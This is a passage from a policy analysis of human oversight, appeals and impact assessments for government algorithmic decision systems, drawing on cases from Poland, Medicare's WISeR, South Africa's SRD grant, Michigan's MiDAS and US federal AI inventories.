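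None of these studies tested what happens when officials regularly learn how their cases turned out. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment asked for this feedback, and testing it seems the most useful next step.

### Why officials go along with the system

*El Estado algorítmico*, a study of VioGén and RisCanvi based on laws, technical assessments and official documents, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU AI Act is ineffective in practice. The Allegheny evidence suggests this conclusion is too broad. Whether officials catch mistakes depends a good deal on how the agency organises their work. *How context matters* (2025), which draws on the Polish case, therefore considers policy, organisation, professional culture and technology as well as the mental limitations of staff.

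The simplest reason officials accept the software's result is lack of time. One short-staffed Polish job centre saw 60 to 70 people a day and allowed about seven minutes per interview. If a written justification took another five minutes, a case in which the counsellor changed the profile would have taken about 12 minutes, while accepting the software's result took one click. Some counsellors also skipped questions they thought they could answer themselves, so some profiles were based partly on guesses.

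The effect may get worse with practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who received direct answers came to rely on them more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. An agency that tests its officials in their first week could therefore overestimate how well they catch errors. Spatola recommends testing them again after they have used the system for a long time.

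Targets influence which cases officials are willing to argue for. Poland's 2014 reform gave job centres with better results extra money, which they could share among staff as bonuses. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that staff then gave scarce places on employment programmes to the most promising candidates. Giving these officials more discretion might only help them meet their targets.

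Fear of blame might also lead a sensible official to follow a score she doubts, even if she is right more often than the software. If a counsellor accepts a bad result, part of the blame falls on the software and whoever bought it, but if she wrongly changes a result, the mistake is hers and her written reasons are on record. Requiring reasons only for departures from the score makes this worse. An agency could instead ask for two lines of reasons in a random share of all cases, whether or not the official follows the score, so that agreeing is no longer an easy way to avoid scrutiny. The Allegheny screeners sometimes departed from the score even where they needed a supervisor's approval, so some obstacles to overriding a score are tolerable if officials have good information and managers who listen.

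### Paying the reviewer from the savings

Payment can affect a whole company's attitude to supervision. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, began a programme called WISeR on 1 January 2026. The programme applies in six states to selected services, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. Private companies use AI and other software to check whether a patient meets Medicare's existing requirements for the service. A doctor can ask for approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it.

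The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme, announced in June 2025 that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make every final decision that a service does not meet the conditions. Software can therefore speed up an approval, but a clinician must make any final refusal. The compromise suggested earlier for benefits divides the work in much the same way.

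The difficulty is that the company paying the clinician can earn money when she refuses care. CMS gives each company a share of the money Medicare saves when the company's reviews prevent unnecessary care. Suppose a procedure costs $10,000 and the company's share is 10 per cent (both figures are invented). If the software recommends refusal and the clinician agrees, the company may earn $1,000. If she spends half an hour on the records and approves the procedure, the company earns nothing from the case and still has to pay for her time. The company can encourage refusals without asking for them, by giving her more cases per hour or promoting colleagues who get through them faster.

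In The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger describes this as a system that profits by saying no. The companies do have an incentive to refuse treatment, but doctors in traditional Medicare also earn more by providing more treatment, and some of the services they bill for do patients no good. CMS adjusts the companies' payments for how quickly they decide and for the experience of doctors and patients. These adjustments should discourage delay and rudeness, but they won't necessarily prevent wrong refusals.

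To show that the clinicians are a real check, CMS would have to publish, for each company, how often the software recommended refusal, how often a clinician disagreed, and how long the clinicians spent on each case. It would also need independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals, because many patients don't appeal. A simpler remedy would be to pay the companies a flat fee per review and deduct money for wrong decisions in either direction. The companies would then have no reason to prefer a refusal, though CMS would have to pay them even if they saved Medicare nothing.

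### What an agency would have to record

Barcelona's city employment service, Barcelona Activa, shows that an agency can learn little from keeping people involved if it doesn't record what they do. Its analysts choose search terms, run them through a commercial recruitment platform and pick a shortlist for the employer. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79 per cent of the rate for men.

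The audit couldn't establish whether the platform or the analysts caused the gap. Barcelona Activa had no record of the search terms, of the candidates the platform left out, or of why an analyst rejected someone. It didn't systematically record what happened after it sent the shortlist, and the supplier kept its ranking method secret. The overall gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 over the five years, but the service can't explain why.

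To show that supervision works, an agency should save the system's original result, with the data and software version behind it, before an official can change anything. Otherwise it can't work out what would have happened without the official. It should also log changes to the input data, since Polish counsellors influenced results by changing it. For each case, it needs to record the official's decision, the time they spent, the information they opened and, where it asks for them, brief reasons.

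It also has to find out the truth about some cases that nobody disputed. In the example above, officials correctly overrode 57 flags but accepted 1,083, of which 923 were false. If the agency properly investigated 100 of the accepted flags, chosen at random, it would find about 85 false ones. That might take one official a couple of weeks, and the agency would learn far more from it than from the override rate. Investigating a sample of the overrides would show whether officials were also clearing people who had made wrongful claims.

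Finding missed cases takes more checking. Of the 8,860 claims the software didn't flag, 40 were wrongful, fewer than one in 200. A random sample of 100 would probably contain none, so the agency would need a sample of 1,000 to find four or five. It could check unflagged claims less often than flagged ones.

The figures should also include people without a valid assessment. Between 2017 and 2022, 79 per cent of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Either staff had not done one or it had expired. Validators had no valid rating to correct for these prisoners, and the 3.2 per cent override rate leaves them out.

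With these records, the agency could fill in a table like Anna and Ben's from real cases. Dribia Data Research recommends a report on RisCanvi's accuracy and bias at least every six months, and the officials' results could go in the same report. The agency should also break these results down by official, because the bail judges differed so much. It would need to be careful with small numbers, because someone who got three of four overrides wrong last year may just have been unlucky. Each official should see her own results, including what the random checks found in the cases where she agreed with the system.

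## Do people succeed in challenging decisions they cannot see into?

When an official accepts a wrong flag, it is left to the affected person to object. That person then has to learn of the decision, work out what went wrong, file in time, manage without the money while waiting, and win. If four in five people got through each of these steps, only about a third would get through all five, and at some steps far more than one in five drop out.

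### Finding out

A Dutchman named Jason waited a long time for social housing without being invited to view a home, while others in his position were invited. He asked for his data and learned that software had ruled him out at the first selection stage because of an error in calculating his income. According to PPC Land (2026), researchers working for the Dutch data protection authority described this situation to 1,480 residents in April 2025, and only 36 per cent thought an algorithm was a probable cause.

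In the same survey, 37 per cent didn't know about the right to human intervention in automated decisions. The same share, possibly including some of the same people, believed they had a right "not to be treated by a computer", which the researchers had made up.

About 19 per cent had experienced an adverse decision that the organisation couldn't explain. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent went to the regulator and 39 per cent didn't complain. Among those who didn't complain, 31 per cent didn't know they could, 27 per cent didn't know where or how, and 18 per cent saw no point.

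These percentages come from small numbers of people, since 19 per cent of the sample is about 280. The question covered any unexplained decision by a company or the government, although PPC Land calls the decisions automated. The respondents belonged to an online panel, and only 15 per cent of those invited completed the questionnaire. People who volunteer for online surveys probably find it easier than most to look up their rights.

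Lawyers have trouble with this step too. *AI and automation* (Leslie, 2024) reports on a meeting of British lawyers and campaigners, held by the legal charity Public Law Project. Many had clients who had received unfair decisions but couldn't find out what part automation had played. Authorities often refused their information requests on the grounds that disclosure would harm law enforcement, with little sign that they had considered whether it would.

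### Guessing at the reason

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what the Canadian government published about a visa system with what applicants tell one another online. The system sorts visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. It can find an applicant eligible automatically, but only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the sorting rules. In its algorithmic impact assessment, the immigration department placed the system at Level II and described its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The peer reviewers praised the system's decision tree model for being transparent.

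The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums and used software to group them by topic. About 5 per cent were in groups specifically about visitor visas. In one post, a traveller described a friend who had needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and an officer refused him because his finances were insufficient. The traveller asked whether that really wasn't enough. People in such discussions offer advice based on their own cases, such as proving that you own property, getting a letter from your employer and giving no hint that you might want to immigrate.

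Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the assessment and these accounts. Applicants can't see the criteria, however clear the model is to a reviewer. They suspect that nationality and place of application matter, which the assessment hardly discusses. Waiting also disrupts their lives in ways the assessment doesn't count. One woman, due to give birth in November, wanted her parents with her. She had already applied for them twice and worried that another refusal could hurt their chances later.

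The posts come from people who chose to write, and the researchers don't treat them as representative. They are also better evidence about unexplained refusals than about the software. An officer refused each application, so publishing the decision tree wouldn't have told the traveller how much money his friend needed. The department completed the assessment, commissioned a peer review and published both, but applicants were still asking strangers what the officer wanted.

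The pregnant woman was considering a new application rather than a challenge. That is understandable, because a refused visitor has no ordinary appeal in Canada and must ask the Federal Court for permission to have the decision reviewed. But people who reapply instead are not counted in figures on legal challenges, even if the first refusal was wrong.

### What a success rate measures

Social Security Disability Insurance pays Americans who can no longer work because of illness or injury. About 3 in 10 applications are approved at the first stage, according to an official report cited by Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants. Refused applicants have 60 days to appeal. A different examiner first reconsiders the claim, and anyone refused again can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In a later release, Allsup (2026) reports that six in ten people give up after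 the first refusal, and that judges approve about half of the claims they hear. The company sells help with appeals, so it has an interest in making them look worthwhile, and its figure for people who give up is best treated as rough.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 applicants. It also assumes that reconsideration succeeds for one person in seven, and that 40 of those refused a second time do not challenge the decision further.

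| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 |
| Refused at first | 700 |
| Give up | 420 |
| Win at reconsideration | 40 |
| Give up after reconsideration | 40 |
| Win at a hearing | 100 |
| Lose at a hearing | 100 |

Half of the people who get a hearing win, but only 140 of the 700 people refused at first, or 20 per cent, end up with a benefit. The other 460 claims were not looked at again after the claimants gave up. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the appeal statistics show only that the agency wrongly refused between 140 people, if all 460 of these refusals were right, and 600, if all were wrong. That is between 20 and 86 per cent of first refusals.

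The people who give up may have weaker claims, since some will have read the refusal and accepted it. But they may also have stronger claims, because severe depression or brain injury makes it harder to fill in forms by a deadline. A win at a hearing doesn't always mean that the first examiner made a mistake, because claimants can bring new medical evidence and some have become more ill since the first decision.

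Allsup reports that 76 per cent of its customers win at a hearing. Good representation probably helps, but such a company can also turn away claimants who are likely to lose.

Success rates don't show whether an appeal was decided too late to help the person who made it. The Contrarian describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana whose benefits stopped under the state's automated system because she had missed an appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died, and the statistics count it as a success.

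### South Africa: an appeal that repeats the check

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for people aged 18 to 59 with almost no income. About 8 million people now receive the R370 a month. Software checks applicants against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity. It also gets information from banks, and the agency refuses the grant if more than R624 was paid into an applicant's accounts in a month.

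An article in Daily Maverick gives the example of an applicant with no income who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The bank check counts those deposits as the applicant's own means. It would also count a loan, or money received for a cousin who has no account.

She could appeal only online and within 90 days, and the regulations barred her from submitting anything she hadn't provided with her application, so she couldn't use the funeral bill. According to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*, the tribunal consults the agency's records, the bank checks and the databases, so it sees the same deposits that led to the refusal. She also had to file a separate appeal for each month the agency refused her.

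*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, the barrister for two organisations challenging the system, told the court that people file about a million appeals a month and lose 99 per cent of them. Appeals in this system repeat the original check and applicants can't add anything, so one would expect nearly all of them to fail whether or not the original decisions were right.

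Estimates of the errors count different things. A 2021 report by researchers at the University of Cape Town and others suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent. Brickhill gave a similar figure of up to 33 per cent. The share of refusals that are wrong could be much higher, and the 2021 report suggested that almost all refusals might be wrong. But its estimate was inferred partly from the age of the unemployment data, and no one had checked a random sample of refusals.

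The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants won in the High Court in January 2025. The judge, Twala (2025), noted in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government had argued that applicants should keep their entries up to date. Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government. He held that the bank check was unfair because it ignored what a deposit was for, and adopted the social security agency's own description of the check as a blunt instrument.

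He ruled that regular money from work, business or investments counts as income, and that other support counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it. This excludes the funeral collection. He struck down the database and bank checks, the online-only application and the ban on new evidence in appeals. The state had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow.

Twala also concluded that the government was using the barriers to save money. It estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new rules came in during April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital application process. That is only part of the explanation, because the same rules cut the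 income limit from R595 to R350. (A later settlement raised it to R624.)

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. A lawyer for the social development department argued that its staff could never handle 15 million people a month by hand. He pointed to kiosks where people can get help, but Brickhill said only some offices had them. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones or digital skills. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, although much of the dispute over cost is about the grant's size and income limit.

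The judges reserved their decision. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the department was still waiting for the ruling on 25 November and had postponed its plan for a permanent replacement because of the delay.

The department's point about numbers is a good reason not to rely on appeals. If officials spent ten minutes reading the evidence in each of a million appeals a month, they would need about 167,000 hours, or some 1,100 people working full-time. Asking applicants about a deposit before refusing them would be cheaper, and many would never need to appeal.

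People who win a challenge don't always get paid, either. Both sides in the High Court accepted that 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants went unpaid each month.

### Reasoning that never reaches the judge

Examiners who make the first decision on an American disability claim must use a program called eCAT. It takes them through the five steps in the regulations, from whether the claimant is working to whether she could do another job, and produces a standard explanation from their answers. That explanation becomes part of the record that judges read. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that a mandatory program like this can exclude a lawful line of reasoning without anyone outside the agency noticing.

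Suppose a program has fields for how much a claimant can lift and how long she can stand, but none for how often migraines would keep her off work. The law would allow the examiner to find her disabled because of the migraines, but he completes every field and refuses the claim. The judge reads an explanation about lifting and standing and can't tell whether the examiner dismissed the migraines or had nowhere to record them. The claimant has no reasoning about migraines to dispute.

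Talbert describes a case in which software changed how examiners apply a rule. In version 9.0 of eCAT, the Social Security Administration stopped examiners from using Rule 204.00 to settle a claim outright, without changing the regulation itself. Since the rule leads to refusal when an examiner applies it directly, the change may well have helped claimants. But the agency could have made a harmful change in the same way, without public notice or comment. The US immigration enforcement agency made a more drastic change when it removed "release" from the recommendations its detention software could make. One study estimated that this halved the number of people released.

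Talbert doesn't identify a claimant who lost because eCAT left something out. A disability hearing also starts afresh, so the woman with migraines could testify about them and bring her doctor's notes. Omissions matter most for people who give up before the hearing, because they see only the standard explanation. Talbert wants agencies to publish which options such programs offer and in what order, and to consult the public before a change that substantially narrows them. Sending claimants the blank form as well would cost little, and a claimant could easily see from it that nobody asked about her migraines.

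### Michigan: what a full review found

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. Where employers had given a total for three months, the software could spread it evenly across the weeks and so show earnings in weeks when the person had none. Robodebt did much the same with annual pay.

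When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. She had ten days to say whether she had intentionally given false information and to choose from a list of reasons for believing that she was entitled to the money. Many people had stopped claiming by then and no longer looked at their accounts. If a claimant didn't reply in time, or chose certain answers, the system recorded a finding of fraud, often without any employee reading the file.

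The agency then sent her a notice accusing her of intentionally misleading it, but didn't set out the facts behind the accusation. She had 30 days to appeal. Some people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, with interest at 12 per cent a year. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

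The agency stopped making these findings automatically in August 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93 per cent were not fraud. It had reviewed the rest by August 2017. The agency did the first review itself, and the cases were completed findings of fraud that carried penalties, although The Contrarian describes it as an audit of the software's flags.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share reversed | People wrongly found to have committed fraud (approx.) |
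|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software and an employee | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| **All** | **62,784** | **70%** | **44,100** |

Appeal statistics can't supply this kind of figure, because the agency checked the cases of people who had never appealed. Some of the 44,100 may still have received too much money by mistake, but that isn't fraud and doesn't justify a fourfold penalty. The lower error rate in the second row suggests that employees helped, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, more than four in ten of the findings they took part in were wrong.

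Lawsuits did much to bring about the review. Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in 2015, and in a 2017 settlement the agency agreed to review the findings. It refunded about $21 million. A separate class action in the state courts sought compensation for the harm. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019. In July 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. That October, nine years after it switched on the software, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

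### Who can get the rule changed

For most people, an individual appeal is still the quickest way to recover their money, but it is a poor way to stop a faulty system, partly because the agency can concede. Leslie reports that many clients have their immediate problem solved before the case reaches court, which leaves a possibly unlawful system in use. Clients who need money for rent have good reason to accept such an offer, even though it doesn't help others affected by the system. Robodebt continued for years while a tribunal cancelled individual debts.

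Group litigation avoids this problem because the agency can't end the case by paying one person. A group case can also force the agency to disclose documents and explain its methods. The South African organisations sued partly in the public interest and obtained a ruling on the bank check itself, which no single appellant could have got from the tribunal. But they began the case in July 2023 and are still waiting for a final decision. Such cases also need lawyers who can work for years without payment from their clients. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, successfully challenged an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care in Arkansas, but The Contrarian points out that one lawyer can't keep up with systems across a whole country.

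An ombudsman costs the complainant nothing and can investigate a whole system, but can usually only recommend changes. Alshehri (2026), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice*, finds that lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and lack of expertise hinder British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen when they review automated decisions. Giving one of these bodies more power wouldn't help much if it still couldn't understand the system.

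Auditors can examine the files of people who never complained, so an audit is the best way to measure how many decisions are wrong. However, an agency may control access to those files.

Journalists can find people who didn't know they had been wronged and put pressure on a government to act, although they can't order a refund. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that came from its faulty accounting software, Horizon. Reporters had covered the problem since 2009, and more than 500 managers won a group action in 2019, but by January 2024 courts had overturned only about 100 of more than 900 convictions. Then a television drama about the managers caused a public outcry, and within five months Parliament passed a law quashing all the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Appeals alone would have taken many more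 years to clear them. Horizon kept accounts and didn't decide who was guilty, so it isn't an automated decision system in the usual sense, but the managers had the same difficulty disproving a computer's figure as people who challenge automated decisions.

These routes work best together. In Texas, a homeless father called the state repeatedly after it refused him food stamps, and nobody could tell him why. Legal aid lawyers traced the refusal to an eligibility system that was wrongly turning away thousands of people. He couldn't have discovered that from his refusal letter, and an auditor might not have known to look for it without cases like his.

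### Reopening everyone else's case

Suppose a faulty rule wrongly cuts 10,000 people's payments. If four in ten appeal, the same share who carry on after a first refusal in the American example, and the tribunal rules in favour of all of them, the other 6,000 still lose their money. If the agency keeps the rule, it will also cut new claimants' payments next month.

A duty to reopen similar cases would change this. When a tribunal found that a rule or data source had caused an error, the agency would have to appeal by a fixed deadline or stop using that rule or source. If the finding stood, the agency would have to identify everyone affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to apply. It should also publish how many cases it had corrected, so that outsiders could judge whether the number was plausible.

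The duty would have to cover cases that the agency concedes. Otherwise agencies would have one more reason to settle with anyone who looked likely to win. A concession could result from something particular to one person, such as a lost payslip, so the agency should have to record whether it did. An auditor could then check a sample of these records.

Some agencies voluntarily review similar cases after losing one in court. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began reviewing about 1.6 million disability benefit claims in 2018, after a court ruled against its rules on people who can't travel because of psychological distress. But when a court rejects the department's reading of the law in a test case, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally prevents other claimants from using that decision to get arrears for the period before it. The person who brought the case may therefore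 receive years of back payments that someone with identical facts does not.

The argument for such a limit is that governments need to know what they owe, and a ruling about an old rule could produce an enormous bill. This concern is serious, but it is weaker when the agency had already lost several cases on the same point, because it could have reduced the bill by dropping the rule sooner. A time limit that began with the first ruling against the agency would give it some certainty and make delay expensive.

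Reopening decisions is easy when the error lies in a fixed rule and the right data are on file, since the agency can correct the rule and run the old cases again. It is harder when the agency never collected the facts it needs. South Africa's social security agency has no record of which deposits were funeral collections and which were wages, so it would have to ask people, some of whom would have changed their phone numbers or died. In Michigan, the agency had to go back through more than 60,000 findings. It could have avoided most of that work by having an employee properly investigate a few hundred of them in the first month.

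## Do assessments change what governments deploy?

Assessments before launch are meant to prevent problems that agencies would otherwise have to fix afterwards, as Michigan did. It is hard to tell whether they do, partly because people may mean different things when they call an assessment a success.

People who say an assessment worked may mean only that the agency completed it. Or they may mean that its answers match what the system does, that it led the agency to change, delay or drop the system, or that the people whose cases the system handles ended up better off than they would have been without the assessment.

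Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier examples fills in every field of the assessment form for its fraud software. It correctly reports that the software flags only 5 per cent of the people who are paid the right amount, but leaves out that nearly three in four flags are wrong. A reviewer points this out and the agency raises the threshold for flagging someone, so the assessment has changed the system. Managers then assume the shorter list is reliable and suspend payments without phoning anyone first. Some people could be worse off than under the original plan, even though the assessment otherwise worked as intended.

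| Test | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Completed | A dated assessment for every system that needed one |
| Accurate | An outsider's check of the answers against files, code or results |
| Changed the system | The plan before and after, with the reason for each difference |
| People better off | Their outcomes, compared with those of similar people whose agency did no assessment |

Most research concerns completion, because anyone with a public list can count.

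### Counting assessments

The Dutch government keeps an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems its bodies use. When the list reached 1,000 entries in 2025, the Dutch data protection authority found that only 5 per cent had a fundamental rights assessment. According to the authority's statement, republished by Privacy-Web, more than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. The authority wanted registration to be compulsory for government.

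Agencies may still have examined some of the other 95 per cent. For example, the health care inspectorate uses a decision tree to choose which new care providers to look at first, and the tool's entry in the Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, which is narrower in scope. Agencies may also have done assessments without recording them.

The Netherlands Court of Audit avoided some of these problems by asking 70 government organisations directly. According to Tweakers' report on the results, *Rekenkamer*, the organisations were using 120 AI systems and could not show that they had weighed the risks of 54 per cent of them. Only 5 per cent of the 433 systems they reported, including trials and discontinued ones, appeared in the public register.

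Canada has a clearer duty, because federal departments must publish an assessment before a system covered by the directive goes into production. In November 2025 the government released its first AI register, which lists 409 systems. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would give a poor measure of compliance.

One reason is that many of the 409 systems don't need an assessment. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86 per cent are for government employees. Many of these search legal databases, summarise documents or help staff write code, whereas the directive covers systems that make or support decisions about clients. About 44 per cent of the 409 were still in development, so any duty to publish did not yet apply. The directive also covers software that follows fixed rules, which an AI register may leave out, so some of the 40 assessments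 might concern systems that aren't among the 409.

Leaving out the 86 per cent doesn't solve the problem, because the label describes a system's users, who may not be the people it affects. Canada's border agency has a tool called Fuzzy Search that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its users are border officers, so it could easily be mistaken for an internal tool, but it also affects the travellers they pull aside. Data use is no better a guide, because about 88 of the systems use personal information and about 100 entries don't specify their data, so the true number could be anywhere from 88 to 188.

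Other evidence does suggest that few assessments are public. Das and colleagues noticed few completed ones in the register, and they cite a tracker run from Western University in Ontario that records public government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. That figure doesn't separate tools that legally needed an assessment from those that didn't, so it isn't a rate of law-breaking either. The government could settle the matter by adding one field to its register that states whether the directive applies to each system and, if it does, links to the assessment.

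Even that would not cover systems missing from the register. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to process visa, study permit and work permit applications. Many lawyers and applicants know the tool by name, but no entry has that name, so an applicant who suspects that it affected her refusal can't look it up. The department has long maintained that Chinook isn't AI, which may explain its absence.

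### Whether the answers are right

A completed assessment form can be wrong. For example, the published assessment of Canada's visa-sorting system rated the system's effect on rights lower than applicants' accounts would suggest.

In October 2026 the Dutch central government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, published two studies that looked at content, summarised in Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). For one study, the auditors read 37 register entries from ten national bodies. Staff had nearly always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but the more substantive fields usually fell short of the publication standard. Under "considerations", where agencies should weigh the case for and against an algorithm, they listed almost only advantages. The field for impact assessments was empty in two-thirds of the entries,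 and an outsider couldn't follow a third of the entries.

The auditors compared entries with a standard but did not rerun the algorithms, so they could not determine how many statements were false. But an entry for a risk-selection system that lists no drawbacks is almost certainly incomplete.

For the other study, the auditors visited eight bodies, including the tax administration and the employee insurance agency, to see how they used the government's Algorithm Framework, which gathers the rules and advice for algorithms in one place. Six of the eight hardly knew the framework beforehand, and staff who build and run algorithms found it too complicated. Only three bodies could largely show that their algorithm complied with the GDPR, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators tied to their purpose. The lack of indicators seems the most serious finding, because without them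 an agency can't discover later that its assessment was too optimistic.

Five of the ten bodies in the register study had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and it wasn't always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. Municipalities depend heavily on suppliers, so they may well have the same problem.

The United States has a larger set of records. Its government publishes an annual inventory of AI uses outside defence and intelligence, and the 2025 edition has about 3,600 entries. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. Systems had no permanent identifiers, so the researchers matched entries by title, description and office, and checked uncertain pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

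Some accounts contradicted each other. PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not.

Agencies had to describe the potential effects on people of each high-impact use already in operation, but they left the question blank for 102 of about 227 uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the blanks. Only 18 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation had established training for their operators, and agencies didn't explain what those operators learned about overriding a result.

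Das and colleagues studied what agencies wrote, not what they did. An agency may have run a careful trial and left the answer blank, or given a full answer without running a trial.

### The American deadline

The US government came closer than Canada or the Netherlands to testing whether requiring assessments changes government systems. Under memorandum M-25-21, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements for each high-impact use or end that use.

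FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the AI risk management deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that agencies variously complied, withdrew systems or relabelled them.

| Agency | What changed | What remained unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development | Whether any of the 90 systems changed |
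| Labor | Reported pausing or ending every use that fell short | Which ones, and why |
| State | Retired one use that had been a pilot | No information on appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Reported removing uses that fell short | Independent review and monitoring for its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use didn't meet every requirement |
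| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | It gave FedScoop no explanation |

Veterans Affairs is the most informative case. Before the deadline, it had left potential effects blank for 94 deployed uses. Afterwards, it had completed the fields for 90 and withdrawn four. A deadline backed by a duty to stop evidently gets forms filled in. This one may also have removed four systems, about 4 per cent, though a system sent back to development may return. Nobody outside the department can tell whether staff changed any of the other 90 or only recorded what they were already doing.

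FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classed this tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver. An agency that can reclassify a system has little reason to apply for a waiver, which it must report to the Office of Management and Budget.

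The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not published updates when FedScoop wrote. Homeland Security had experienced a partial government shutdown of more than 50 days, but it had also had a year's notice. It published its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reviews the changes.

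The most important case was the retirement of the Hurricane Score. The immigration enforcement agency had used this tool since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. This is the kind of system an assessment duty ought to catch. The agency dropped it about three months after the deadline, but the department didn't give a reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the score had been less helpful than the agency had hoped. If she is right, the agency might have dropped it even without a deadline.

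The written record on the Hurricane Score had been getting worse. Das and colleagues found that the 2024 entry listed bias and false positives as risks and referred to an established process for contesting a result. The 2025 entry no longer listed bias as a risk and stated that the law precluded appeals. There was no explanation for either change.

The immigration agency also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs, only months after introducing it. It moved a licence plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to the pilot stage, where the minimum requirements don't apply to small, short trials. It deleted the reader's safeguard fields, which had contained only the words "in-progress". The airport security agency moved a screening tool called Answer Engine up to high-impact, but the tool went live in June with the appeals requirement marked as not applicable.

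Das and colleagues point out that a safeguard can be missing from a new edition of the inventory for at least four reasons. The government may have stopped asking about it, the agency may have reclassified the system, staff may have left the field blank, or the system itself may have changed. The entry looks the same in each case, but only a change to the system makes a difference to the people it affects.

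### Leaving the category

Reclassification is the easiest way to comply, since it removes the duties without any work on the system. Das and colleagues followed 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, 44 of them, about one in six, were outside the high-impact category. Agencies had moved 16 to a middle category, which requires a written reason and is meant for uses that look high-impact but that agencies say are not. They had moved the other 28 to the lowest category, which doesn't require a written reason, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

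The written reasons were also weak. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its uses in the middle category, and that sentence mostly repeated the official definition. Across the government, 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts.

This does not prove widespread evasion, because the definition had changed slightly between the two years and some of the old labels were probably too cautious. A general office assistant such as Copilot, for example, does not seem to need an appeals process. Some uses also moved to a higher category. Of the 1,045 uses labelled in 2024 as affecting neither rights nor safety, 902 were in the lowest category a year later, so as many as 143 moved up. One would expect far fewer if agencies had cared only about avoiding work.

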